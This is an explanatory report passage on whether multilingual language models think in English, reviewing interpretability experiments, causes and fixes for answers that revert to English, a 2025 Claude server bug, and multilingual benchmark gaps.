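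English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They beat vectors computed from that language. Schut and colleagues argue that every language's vectors should work about equally well in a space that belonged equally to all languages, so they conclude that models select these words in an English-centric space.

The result is causal evidence that English-derived vectors can control French or Mandarin text, but it is weaker evidence that models normally work through English. A vector computed from a few sentences is a noisy estimate of a concept, and the estimate is probably most accurate in the language the model handles best. English vectors could therefore work better than vectors from other languages even if the underlying concept were not tied to any language.

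Another of their experiments fits the concept account rather well. They took a fact that the model knew in two languages, such as the capital of Canada, and supposed that each hidden state is the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the language. Blending the Dutch and English versions should then leave the answer alone:

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch prompt}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English prompt}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

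Blending the states mostly changed the language of the answer, while accuracy held up. The fact therefore seems to be separable from the language used to express it. The blended states also tended to produce English answers, which suggests a pull towards English in the choice of language.

### Swapping the concept and keeping the language

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested that separation more directly with activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the output changes, the copied state must have carried the information that changed.

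The researchers gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, the first to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the second to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token, one layer at a time.

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

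Copying an early layer changed nothing. Copying a layer between 12 and 16 changed the language but not the concept, so the hidden state at those layers specified Italian but not yet the concept of a book. From layer 17 onwards, it specified both. The model therefore determined the output language before the concept. This is some evidence against the popular view that a model finishes its work in English and only then switches to the other language, although the target word itself does appear late. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the reverse.

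A model could still have a separate representation of "book" for each language and a separate route between each pair. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

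If a concept is represented separately from language, averaging a model's internal states for it across languages should preserve the concept and blur the language-specific parts, rather than garble both. Researchers inserted the average for "book" into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt, at the position of the word for "lemon". Llama 2 then produced the Chinese for "book", with higher probability than when they had copied the state from a single prompt. Averaging also improved results in six other models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Cohere and Google. When Llama 2 wrote dictionary definitions from averaged states, they were about as good as the ones it wrote when asked normally.

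None of the five prompts contained English, so the model can move a concept from one set of languages to another without any English in its input. Dumas and colleagues ruled out a separate concept of "book" for each language, but they didn't rule out the pivot account. If Llama 2 converted every language into the English word "book", all five states would contain that word, and averaging them would work just as well.

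### Does an English patch work better?

A comparison with English patches comes closer to separating the two accounts. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with 256 pairs of nouns on EuroLLM, a small European model whose training text was 50% English for most of training and 32.5% at the end. One patch was an average of hidden states from dozens of language pairs that didn't involve English (42 pairs when the task was to translate from French to English, for example). Another was the hidden state from a prompt that copied an English word. If the model's internal code were English, the English patch should work at least about as well as the averaged one.

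When the output was in English, the English patch worked best at first, with the non-English average close behind. When the output was in Chinese or Russian, the non-English average did as well or better throughout training. This surprised Körner and colleagues, who had expected the English patch to do well in those cases.

This result counts against a literal pivot, though less than it might seem to. The non-English patch was an average of many states, which Dumas and colleagues had already shown helps, while the English patch came from a single pair. A fair comparison would need an equally clean English state, perhaps averaged over many English prompts.

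Körner and colleagues had speakers of the languages check the outputs, and found that some of the apparent improvement from averaging came from the model choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model sometimes translated it as "avocado" without the averaged state but as "attorney" with it, because the other languages don't use one word for both. Similarly, the model copied the French *tour* unchanged without the averaged state, but wrote "tower" with it. The averaged concept is less ambiguous than any one word, but averaging doesn't make the model a better translator.

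Körner and colleagues also tested 26 snapshots of EuroLLM from different points in training and found that the shared concepts appear early. Even at that stage, the English patch wasn't far ahead of the non-English average, so the model doesn't seem to have started with an English system and extended it to other languages later.

### English words in French order

Perhaps the best evidence against literal translation comes from word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) applied the logit lens to models translating sentences such as "I saw the red apple" from German into French. English and German put the adjective before the noun, while French puts this one after it (*la pomme rouge*). A model that first translated the sentence into English internally would favour "red" after "the", but the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B favoured "apple".

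In the opposite direction, from French to German, the middle layers favoured "red". The English word in those layers was a translation of the word the model was about to write in the target language. This is hard to reconcile with the model containing an English sentence, but the concept account predicts it. Under that account, the model picks the next concept to express, and the lens labels it in English.

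Patching gave a similar result. In an example from Llama 3, the researchers copied states from an English-to-Dutch prompt into an English-to-French one. From layer 14 the output followed Dutch word order but was still in French, from layer 17 it was in Dutch, and from layer 19 it also expressed the concept from the English-to-Dutch prompt. The changes came in this order in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the effect on word order alone was generally modest and was negligible in the smallest model.

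The smallest model, mGPT, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on data with no dominant language. Its middle layers showed no English, yet it still translated, so a model can evidently do this task without anything that looks like English internally.

### Models trained on other languages

If English shows up in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, another language should be able to take its place. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, compared Llama 2 with eight models that specialise in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Four of the eight were English-centric models that received further pretraining, and the other four learned from a mixture of languages from the beginning.

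| Specialism | English-centric at first (further training text) | Mixed from the beginning (training text) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow (90% Japanese, 10% English) | LLM-jp-3 (49% Japanese, 46% English) |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 (100% Chinese) | Baichuan2 (undisclosed) |
| French | Claire-Mistral (100% French) | Lucie (32% French, 33% English) |
| Arabic | SambaLingo (75% Arabic, 25% English) | Jais (29% Arabic, 59% English) |

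Each model filled in missing words in the language it specialized in. Llama 2 again used English as an intermediate step. The models with further pretraining used both languages, but most still relied mainly on English. The models trained on a mixture relied mainly on the language they specialized in from the early layers on, and used little English. The order of training seems to matter as well as the amount, since models that learned English first still used it even after further training on only Chinese or French.

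The results for French and Arabic are less certain. Lucie sometimes gave more probability to English than to French, probably because some of the English test words are also French words. Zhong and colleagues couldn't check the Arabic test words, which GPT-4 had translated.

LLM-jp seems to work internally in whichever well-learned language is closest to the one it needs to write. When translating *préparation* from French to Chinese, LLM-jp-3 went through the Japanese 準備 before it reached the Chinese 准备, while Llama 2 went through the English "prepar". An earlier study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), found that a previous version of LLM-jp leaned towards Japanese when writing Chinese and towards English when writing French. A model's internal language can also differ from the default language it writes in when given an empty prompt. LLM-jp-3 wrote in English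 nearly two-thirds of the time in Takase and Honda's test, yet it works on Japanese sentences mainly in Japanese.

The earlier study also tried to isolate what turns an English word into a Japanese one. For 30 pairs of words, the researchers took Swallow's hidden state at layer 26, where English was at its strongest, and at layer 40, the last one, and averaged the difference:

$$s = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}\left(h_n^{(40)} - h_n^{(26)}\right)$$

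Adding $s$ to the layer-26 state changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. The large changes were in a small number of the vector's 5,120 entries. If a single vector can convert many different words, the last layers seem to make much the same adjustment every time, rather than translating each English word separately.

### When the content is English too

A few examples are harder to explain as mere labelling. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues asked Llama 2, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts in. The correct answer is April, but the middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The right answer appeared only in the later layers. Labelling could explain why the lens would show the English word for April, but here it showed a different month.

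In the later study, the researchers asked Llama 2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Across the model's layers, the leading answer changed from "English" to "Japanese" and back to "English", which was its final answer. Swallow and LLM-jp-3, which specialise in Japanese, reached "Japanese" in much earlier layers and kept it. The researchers tested 49 questions of this kind in each of the specialised models' languages. Llama 2's middle layers consistently favoured answers about the United States at first, while the specialised models' layers didn't.

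The question about "our country" doesn't name a country, so Llama 2's guess of the United States may only show which country it associates with an unnamed speaker. The school question names Japan, but it is only one example. The two examples together suggest that an English-centric model can bring in American content along with English words, at least temporarily. A concept space that leans towards English could explain this just as well as a pivot through English.

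### Shared circuits

The logit lens describes a hidden state in words, while researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify the features active inside a model and how they influence each other. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Languages shared a larger proportion of their circuitry in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

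Other groups, using different methods, have also found mechanisms that models share across languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use shared circuits for English and Chinese grammar. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* describes a small set of parameters that serve many languages and that models develop gradually as they improve. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, researchers changed a model's output language by altering a few language features in the last layers, which is consistent with the single vector that worked for Swallow.

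Shared features alone don't decide between the two accounts, because a model that sent everything through English would also use the same features for every language. Stronger evidence comes from the *Cross-Layer Transcoders* study, which trained models on several different proportions of English. *Separating Syntax from Language* cites it as showing that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mixture. So English isn't what makes the sharing possible, although it may influence where the shared concepts lie.

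Reasoning models may lean further towards English. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the models' internal predictions in several languages. The predictions developed similarly in each language and broadly matched the pattern for English, which the researchers take as a sign of an English-centred pathway. The match could also mean that all the languages share a common pathway, with English only the usual point of comparison.

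### Different probes, different languages

Most of the evidence for English in the middle layers depends on the logit lens, so it matters whether other methods agree. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states, including the ordinary logit lens and the tuned lens, which first passes each hidden state through a small transformation trained to predict the final one.

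The third method doesn't use tokens at all. Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from text in each language and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which in effect draws one cloud of points per language at each layer. They then calculated which cloud a new hidden state most likely belongs to:

$$P(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\pi_\ell\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_m \pi_m\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

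Here $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of the cloud for language $\ell$, $\Sigma_\ell$ is its spread and $\pi_\ell$ is its weight. This method measures which language's states a given state resembles, whereas the logit lens shows which language the model would produce if it stopped at that state.

They tried all three on 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens assigned far more probability to English than the clouds did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1. For these models, the logit lens still showed a great deal of English when the clouds already favoured the language of the question, as did the tuned lens. For Apertus, a highly multilingual open model from Switzerland, neither the logit lens nor the clouds showed much English.

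The clouds still showed English in some models. Aya 23 shifted markedly but temporarily towards it, and Llama 2 showed a mixture of English and other languages. In Apertus, when the clouds indicated a language other than that of the question, it was almost never English. Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models through pretraining, and at every stage the logit lens and the clouds rarely indicated the same language for the same state.

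No one can say which method is right, because there is no independent record of a model's internal language to check them against. Each method is also biased. The logit lens uses the output matrix, which may favor English words. The tuned lens learns to predict the final state, so it tends to show the output language early, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it.

A low score for English from the clouds doesn't prove that English is absent, just as a high score from the lens doesn't prove that the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the clouds by the language of the text that the states came from. Suppose that every French sentence passed through an English-like code at layer 20 but kept some trace of French. The French cloud at layer 20 would then consist of those English-like states, and the method would still classify a new one as French.

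Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, measured how persistent that trace is. They fed Llama 3.2 1B up to 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the middle layer, at least 98% of the sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. The middle layers evidently still carry information about the language, although some descriptions of the concept space imply that they don't. This is consistent with Dumas and colleagues' account, because if the model adds a language part to a concept part, the language would still be easy to detect. The comparison didn't include English, so it doesn't show how close any of the three languages lies to it.

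### What a causal test would need to show

Comparisons between models are more reliable than statements about any one of them. On simple word tasks, Bayazit and colleagues found English strongest in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, which agrees with the ranking by Schut and colleagues and with the results for Japanese and Chinese models. Instruction tuning changed this pattern little, so it seems to come mainly from pretraining. The 71% for Gemma 2 and 41% for Aya 23 are also best read as a ranking, not as the share of each model's thinking that happens in English.

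The middle layers of Llama 2 and similar English-centric models seem to represent simple concepts in a form that several languages share and that English words match best. There is no direct support for the stronger claim that these models need the English word to produce the Chinese one, and the word-order results count against it. For models trained on a balanced mixture of languages, even the weaker claim often fails, or holds for Japanese as much as for English.

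A decisive experiment would have to remove the English from the model's middle layers. Researchers could identify the part of a middle-layer state that is specific to the English word "flower", remove it during the *fleur* prompt, and see whether the model still outputs 花. If the model depends on the English word, its translations should get much worse, and clearly worse than after removing an equally large Spanish part or a random one. If "flower" disappears from the lens but the translation is still correct, the translation didn't depend on the English word. Experiments so far have added English vectors, swapped concepts or changed the output language, but none has removed the English part.

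Another test could use pairs of words that English translates with a single word. French distinguishes *savoir* (to know a fact) from *connaître* (to know a person), and German makes the same distinction with *wissen* and *kennen*. A model that relied on the English word "know" would lose this distinction when translating from French to German. If patching the model's internal state for *savoir* into a different prompt reliably produced *wissen*, that state must contain more than the English word. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own work, which used only very simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

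Such a test would also have to go beyond single words. Swapping experiments have mostly used nouns in short translation prompts, and models may not process a legal argument in Hindi the same way they process the word for "lemon". The test would need larger models too, since Bayazit and colleagues tested none above nine billion parameters and Körner and colleagues worked mainly with one of 1.7 billion. Only the companies that own the leading commercial models can run it on them, because outsiders can't read or change the hidden states.

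## Why do models revert to English, and what prevents it?

The best-supported cause of English answers is post-training done mostly in English. In experiments, English-only post-training made a model less likely to respond in other languages when it should, and including a small amount of multilingual data nearly solved the problem. Experiments also show that English instructions and a high sampling temperature can cause English to appear in an answer. The evidence that the imbalance in pretraining text causes English answers is indirect, although this is the explanation people give most often.

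### Post-training in English

Marchisio and colleagues ran the monolingual part of their benchmark on four models before and after post-training. The table gives averages for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Line-level pass rate, % | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R (Cohere) | 85.9 | 99.6 |
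| Command R+ (Cohere) | 78.4 | 99.2 |

Before post-training, Llama 2 continued every Korean prompt in Korean, although about 90% of its pretraining text was English. Afterwards it didn't respond to any of them in Korean. The test is easier for base models because they can pass by continuing the text without answering the question. But all four models had this advantage before post-training, and Cohere's still improved afterwards while Meta's got much worse.

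Meta and Cohere's methods differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the language of the training data made the difference. To test that, Marchisio and colleagues post-trained the Command R base model twice, once with English data only and once with other languages added. They trained both versions first on sample answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers.

| Line-level pass rate, % | Monolingual prompts | Cross-lingual prompts |
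|---|---|---|
| Command R base model | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| English sample answers | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| English sample answers and preferences | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual sample answers | 98.3 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual sample answers and preferences | 98.9 | 89.4 |

English sample answers lowered the monolingual pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, and the Arabic rate from 94.9% to 54.1%. The multilingual version reached 98.3%, even though 90% of its sample answers were in English. This is good causal evidence because the two versions started from the same model.

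Marchisio and colleagues think English-centred post-training also caused Llama's collapse, but English-only training reproduced only a small part of it in their experiment. Llama's pretraining may have made it more vulnerable to such training. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) provides better evidence about Llama itself. In its tests, Llama 3 8B passed on 36.5% of the monolingual prompts, while a version with additional multilingual fine-tuning passed on 96.8%. The jump in scores from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 also fits the post-training explanation.

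Multilingual sample answers made no difference on cross-lingual prompts, where both versions scored about 78%. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that those prompts mainly test whether a model can follow an English instruction such as "Reply in French", a skill that models learn well enough from English training. Preference training made stray English words more common in both versions, lowering the word-level pass rate from 96.2% to 90.9% in the English version and from 95.5% to 93.4% in the multilingual one.

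Post-training can therefore greatly change the response language, although Bayazit and colleagues found that it has little effect on the internal language.

### Does the pretraining mix matter?

Llama 2's base model shows that pretraining mostly on English doesn't by itself make a model answer Korean prompts in English. If a shortage of text in a language caused reversion, models should also revert more in languages with less text, but Philippy and colleagues found no strong relationship in their six small models between the amount of text available in a language and how often the models confused it with others. Confusion was more common in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

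That test covered only the 15 languages of the Language Confusion Benchmark, all of which have a fair amount of text available. Kuang and colleagues, however, saw agents switch more often in low-resource languages such as Lao and Burmese. Both results are correlations, and languages with little text also differ from others in script, tokenization and the quality of test translations.

The mix of languages in pretraining may affect which language a model falls back on more than how often it falls back. When DeepSeek's models failed to reason in Japanese or Thai, they often used Chinese, which is also common in their training data. Researchers could test this directly by pretraining otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages, giving them the same post-training, and comparing their answers.

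### What in the prompt makes a difference

English instructions can make a model much less likely to answer in the language of the question. *LinguaMap* describes a test in which Qwen-3-32B answered exam questions in several languages, first with instructions in the same language and then with instructions in English. The share of answers in the language of the question fell from 45.2% to 8.4%, while accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%. The true drop is probably smaller, because the first average seems to include English questions and the second doesn't. Whether the English answers were mistakes is also debatable, since someone who writes instructions in English may well expect an English answer.

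Naming the language in the prompt makes a model much more likely to respond in it. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, asked Llama 3 8B to summarise news articles in eight languages, writing each request in the article's language. For Hindi articles, 98.5% of the summaries were in the wrong language, but this fell to 0.4% when the request also said to write in Hindi. For Korean articles, the share fell from 99.6% to 27.3%.

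Worked examples in the prompt can help or harm. Marchisio and colleagues found that the Command R base model passed on only 1.1% of cross-lingual prompts, often because it didn't treat the prompt as something to answer. Adding one example question and answer raised this to 90.7%, and adding five raised it to 95.0%. The examples were deliberately in languages other than the one requested, so they showed the model how to do the task without showing it which language to use.

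By contrast, a single example lowered the finished Command R model's monolingual pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. The model did worst on English questions, passing only 5.5% of the time, evidently because an example in another language was enough to stop it from answering in English.

The evidence on long and complex prompts is weaker. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the low scores on their complex prompts to complexity, not length, but those prompts differ from the simple ones in many ways. Length may matter too, since GPT-4 passed on 89.3% of the shortest third of prompts and 71.8% of the longest third. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add irrelevant text to a simple prompt and see whether the model starts to switch languages.

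### How one English token changes an answer

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. It divides every token's score $z_t$ by a number $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Suppose a model is answering in Russian and has written "Вода в озере" ("The water in the lake is"). For simplicity, assume only three tokens can come next.

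| Next token | Score | Probability at $T = 0.3$ | Probability at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| холодная ("cold") | 4 | 96.4% | 66.5% |
| чистая ("clean") | 3 | 3.4% | 24.5% |
| cold | 2 | 0.1% | 9.0% |

The software picks the English word about once in 800 attempts at the lower temperature and about once in 11 at the higher one.

After the model outputs "cold", it calculates the next scores from a text that ends in English. If "and" now scores 4 and its Russian equivalent, "и", scores 3, the answer continues in English 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 97% at $T = 0.3$. The lower temperature, which had made the switch to English less likely, would now help keep the answer in English.

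Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before picking one, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 75%. Here, that would remove "cold" at either temperature, because the Russian words already pass the threshold. An English token can remain only when the model spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

Marchisio and colleagues call the position where an answer switches language a confusion point. They generated Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts using a temperature of 0.7 and the 75% rule, and found nine switches into English among 1,500 tokens, spread over five of the answers. At these confusion points, the rule left an average of 3.56 tokens to choose from, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. In one case the software picked the English word "called" even though it was only the third most likely option, with a probability of 22%. Nine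 switches are too few for firm conclusions, and uncertainty could simply be greater where a writer might naturally use an English term.

Varying the temperature itself gives stronger evidence. Command R's word-level pass rate on monolingual prompts fell as the temperature rose, from 97.2% at zero to 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1. In Japanese and Chinese, it fell to about 75% at a temperature of 1.

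Whole lines in the wrong language depend much less on temperature. On monolingual prompts, the line-level pass rate fell only from 98.8% to 96.8% as temperature rose. On cross-lingual prompts, it was just 68.1% even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In those failures, a token in the wrong language must have been the most likely one at some point. Beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, lowered the cross-lingual pass rate by nearly six points when the software kept ten candidates instead of one.

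Nie and colleagues tested the effect of changing a single token. In each of Llama 3 8B's faulty answers, they replaced the token at the confusion point with the one the model's multilingual version would have written, then let the original model continue. The monolingual pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so changing one token corrected about half of the failures. The gain was larger in Arabic (33% to 71%) than in Korean (23% to 45%). When an answer is entirely in English, the confusion point is its first token, so in many cases the replacement started the answer in the right language.

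### Failure in the last layers

Nie and colleagues then used the tuned lens to decode the next-token predictions at each layer of Llama 3 8B just before each confusion point. English tokens dominated the middle layers in both correct and faulty answers. In correct answers, tokens in the user's language overtook them in the last few layers, while in faulty ones English stayed ahead. These results describe how the failure appears in the model's layers but don't identify its cause.

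To find a cause, they turned to individual neurons. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them in its feed-forward part, and each one adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$. Nie and colleagues scored a neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log P(w \mid h + v) - \log P(w \mid h)$$

The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the final layers. The researchers chose 100 neurons in three ways, set them to zero while the model wrote, and measured how many lines were in the right language.

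| How they chose the 100 neurons | Lines in the right language, % |
|---|---|
| No neurons changed | 35.7 |
| Most often among the top 300 for an answer | 35.8 |
| Highest total importance | 67.1 |
| Largest drop in importance after multilingual fine-tuning | 77.8 |

The first method had almost no effect, so silencing just any 100 active neurons isn't enough. The third method raised the score from 24% to 89% in Chinese, but only from 24% to 40% in Korean. It did little harm on other tasks, as accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and the score on a sentiment test hardly changed. Its practical value is limited because choosing the neurons requires a multilingual version of the model, and that version barely has the problem.

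*LinguaMap* reports a similar result from retraining only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B on 2,000 business exam questions with worked answers in the language of the question. On questions from other subjects, with English instructions, the share of answers in the right language rose from 8.4% to 99.6%, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. Retraining the whole model gave 99.9% of answers in the right language and 78.8% accuracy. The comparison with randomly chosen layers is less useful, because accuracy fell to 1.7%, which suggests that this training broke the model.

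Both experiments show that changing the last layers can prevent reversion, but not that the problem starts there. The output language may already be determined in earlier layers. Dumas and colleagues found that in a translation task, Llama 2 7B had determined the output language by its middle layers. Further training of the last layers could also compensate for a fault earlier in the model.

### Training on the token that goes wrong

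Most training methods penalise an entire Korean answer for one foreign word, even if the rest is good. Choo and colleagues developed token-level policy optimization (TLPO), which changes only what the model does at the point where it switches language.

The model answers a set of training prompts, and the software discards the answers that contain no language errors. In each remaining answer, it finds the first token in a wrong language and lists the model's 16 most likely tokens at that position. The software tries each one, has the model generate three more tokens, and checks the result for wrong-language text. The extra tokens are needed because a single character can span several tokens.

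Each candidate $t_i$ then gets a reward $R_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ determines how strongly training pushes it up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{\pi_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{Z}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_j \pi_j R_j}{\sum_j \pi_j}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \left|\pi_j\,(R_j - \mu)\right|$$

Suppose two Korean tokens have probabilities of 50% and 20%, and a Ukrainian token has 30%. If the Korean tokens score 1 and the Ukrainian token scores 0, then $\mu$ is 0.7 and the three values of $A_i$ are about 0.36, 0.14 and −0.50. Training makes the Ukrainian token less likely and reinforces the Korean tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. This is meant to preserve the relative probabilities of correct tokens. Limiting the size of each update and penalizing movement away from the original model also help preserve them.

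Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with other methods on their four small models. They trained and tested once under the lenient rule, which allows English words, and once under the strict rule.

| Average, % | Clean answers, English allowed | Task accuracy | Clean answers, no English allowed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
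| Direct preference optimization | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

The most impressive result, 99.2% clean answers with almost no loss of accuracy, comes from a test that ignored English words, so it doesn't measure reversion to English. When English counted as an error, TLPO still did best on average, but more than one answer in five contained some English and accuracy fell by two points. Choo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to suppressing a language that the models rely on for knowledge and reasoning.

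The researchers also tried rewarding whole answers, as developers do to keep reasoning traces in the user's language, but the answers kept getting shorter during training. TLPO avoids this by working on single tokens. Training on three wrong-language tokens also lowered the probabilities of other wrong-language tokens.

### Boosting the right tokens

Ukarapol and colleagues' method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the scores it gives to possible next tokens as it writes. The software first lists every token written in the script of the desired language, along with numbers, punctuation and the token that ends an answer. At each step, it adds 5 to the score of each listed token, then turns all the scores into probabilities as usual.

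Adding 5 to a score multiplies that token's weight by $e^5$, or about 148. In the Russian example, with a sampling temperature of 1, the probability of "cold" falls from 9% to less than 0.1%. The relative odds of the two Russian words stay the same because both get the same boost.

The adaptive version intervenes only when the choice of language is uncertain. It compares the most likely token on the list with the most likely one off it. If their probabilities differ by less than 80 percentage points, it adds 1,000 to the score of every token on the list, which in effect rules out all others. If an English term is far more likely than anything on the list, it leaves the scores alone.

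| Summaries in the wrong language, % | Russian | Chinese | French | Korean | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, language not named | 92.5 | 98.9 | 40.6 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Language named in the prompt | 2.9 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| Plain boosting | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

Boosting did better than naming the language in most cases, though naming it already removed most of the errors. The exception was French, where boosting gave no further improvement. This is unsurprising, because a list based on script can't separate French tokens from English ones.

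When Ukarapol and colleagues set the boost too high, the model spelled out English terms in Thai letters where a Thai writer would have used the English abbreviation. The adaptive version avoided this but slowed generation by about 27%, while plain boosting had no measurable effect on speed.

Boosting can also harm a model that doesn't need it. Qwen3-4B already wrote every summary in the right language. Plain boosting lowered its score for overlap with reference summaries in Hindi from 21.8 to 16.6, and adaptive boosting lowered it to 18.4. Ukarapol and colleagues report no loss of quality for this model, but their Hindi results don't support that. Preserving the odds among Hindi tokens doesn't help when the best next token isn't in Hindi script.

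### Faults on the server

Faults in the software that runs a model can also produce text in the wrong language. In August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a wrong setting that the company introduced on 25 August on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting triggered an error in software meant to generate tokens faster, and the error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The same fault also caused syntax errors in code.

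The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers then. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September.

This fault was the opposite of reversion to English, and multilingual training would not have prevented it. Users can't tell the cause from a stray Chinese character alone, but when and where the errors occur are better clues. A learned tendency should appear wherever the same model runs, while this fault began on a particular day and affected only some servers.

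Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, which could plausibly weaken their control over language. Marchisio and colleagues found no such effect in Indonesian when they ran two versions of Command R+ five times each. The compressed version, which stored the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, had an average pass rate of 97.8%, compared with 96.6% for the full version. Their initial comparison had shown the rate falling from 97% to 91% with compression.

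## Are answers less reliable for people who do not write in English?

Yes, but how much less reliable they are depends heavily on the language and the kind of question. On translated exam questions, the strongest models of spring 2026 scored one or two percentage points lower in widely spoken languages than in English, and four to six points lower in low-resource languages. The gap can be much wider on practical questions. Six leading models gave complete, correct answers about US elections 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. Answers in the wrong language account for very little of either gap.

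### Exam questions in 42 languages

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document that describes how the model did on various tests. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes results on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages.

| Accuracy on Global MMLU, % | English | 15 high-resource languages | 14 mid-resource languages | 12 low-resource languages | Lowest single language |
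|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 94.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 88.1 (Kyrgyz) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 93.3 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 83.8 (Yoruba) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92.9 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 82.9 (Igbo) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 71.9 (Igbo) |

The high-resource group includes French, Arabic and Korean, and the mid-resource group includes Hindi, Vietnamese and Telugu. The three strongest models are only slightly less accurate in these languages than in English. In the low-resource languages, most of which are African, the gap is about three times as large or more.

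Using a cheaper model also reduces accuracy much more for people who write in a low-resource language. Sonnet 4.6 scored about one point below Opus 4.8 in English, but 11 points below it in Igbo, a language of Nigeria. Sonnet 4.6 got 28% of the questions wrong in Igbo, compared with 8% in English.

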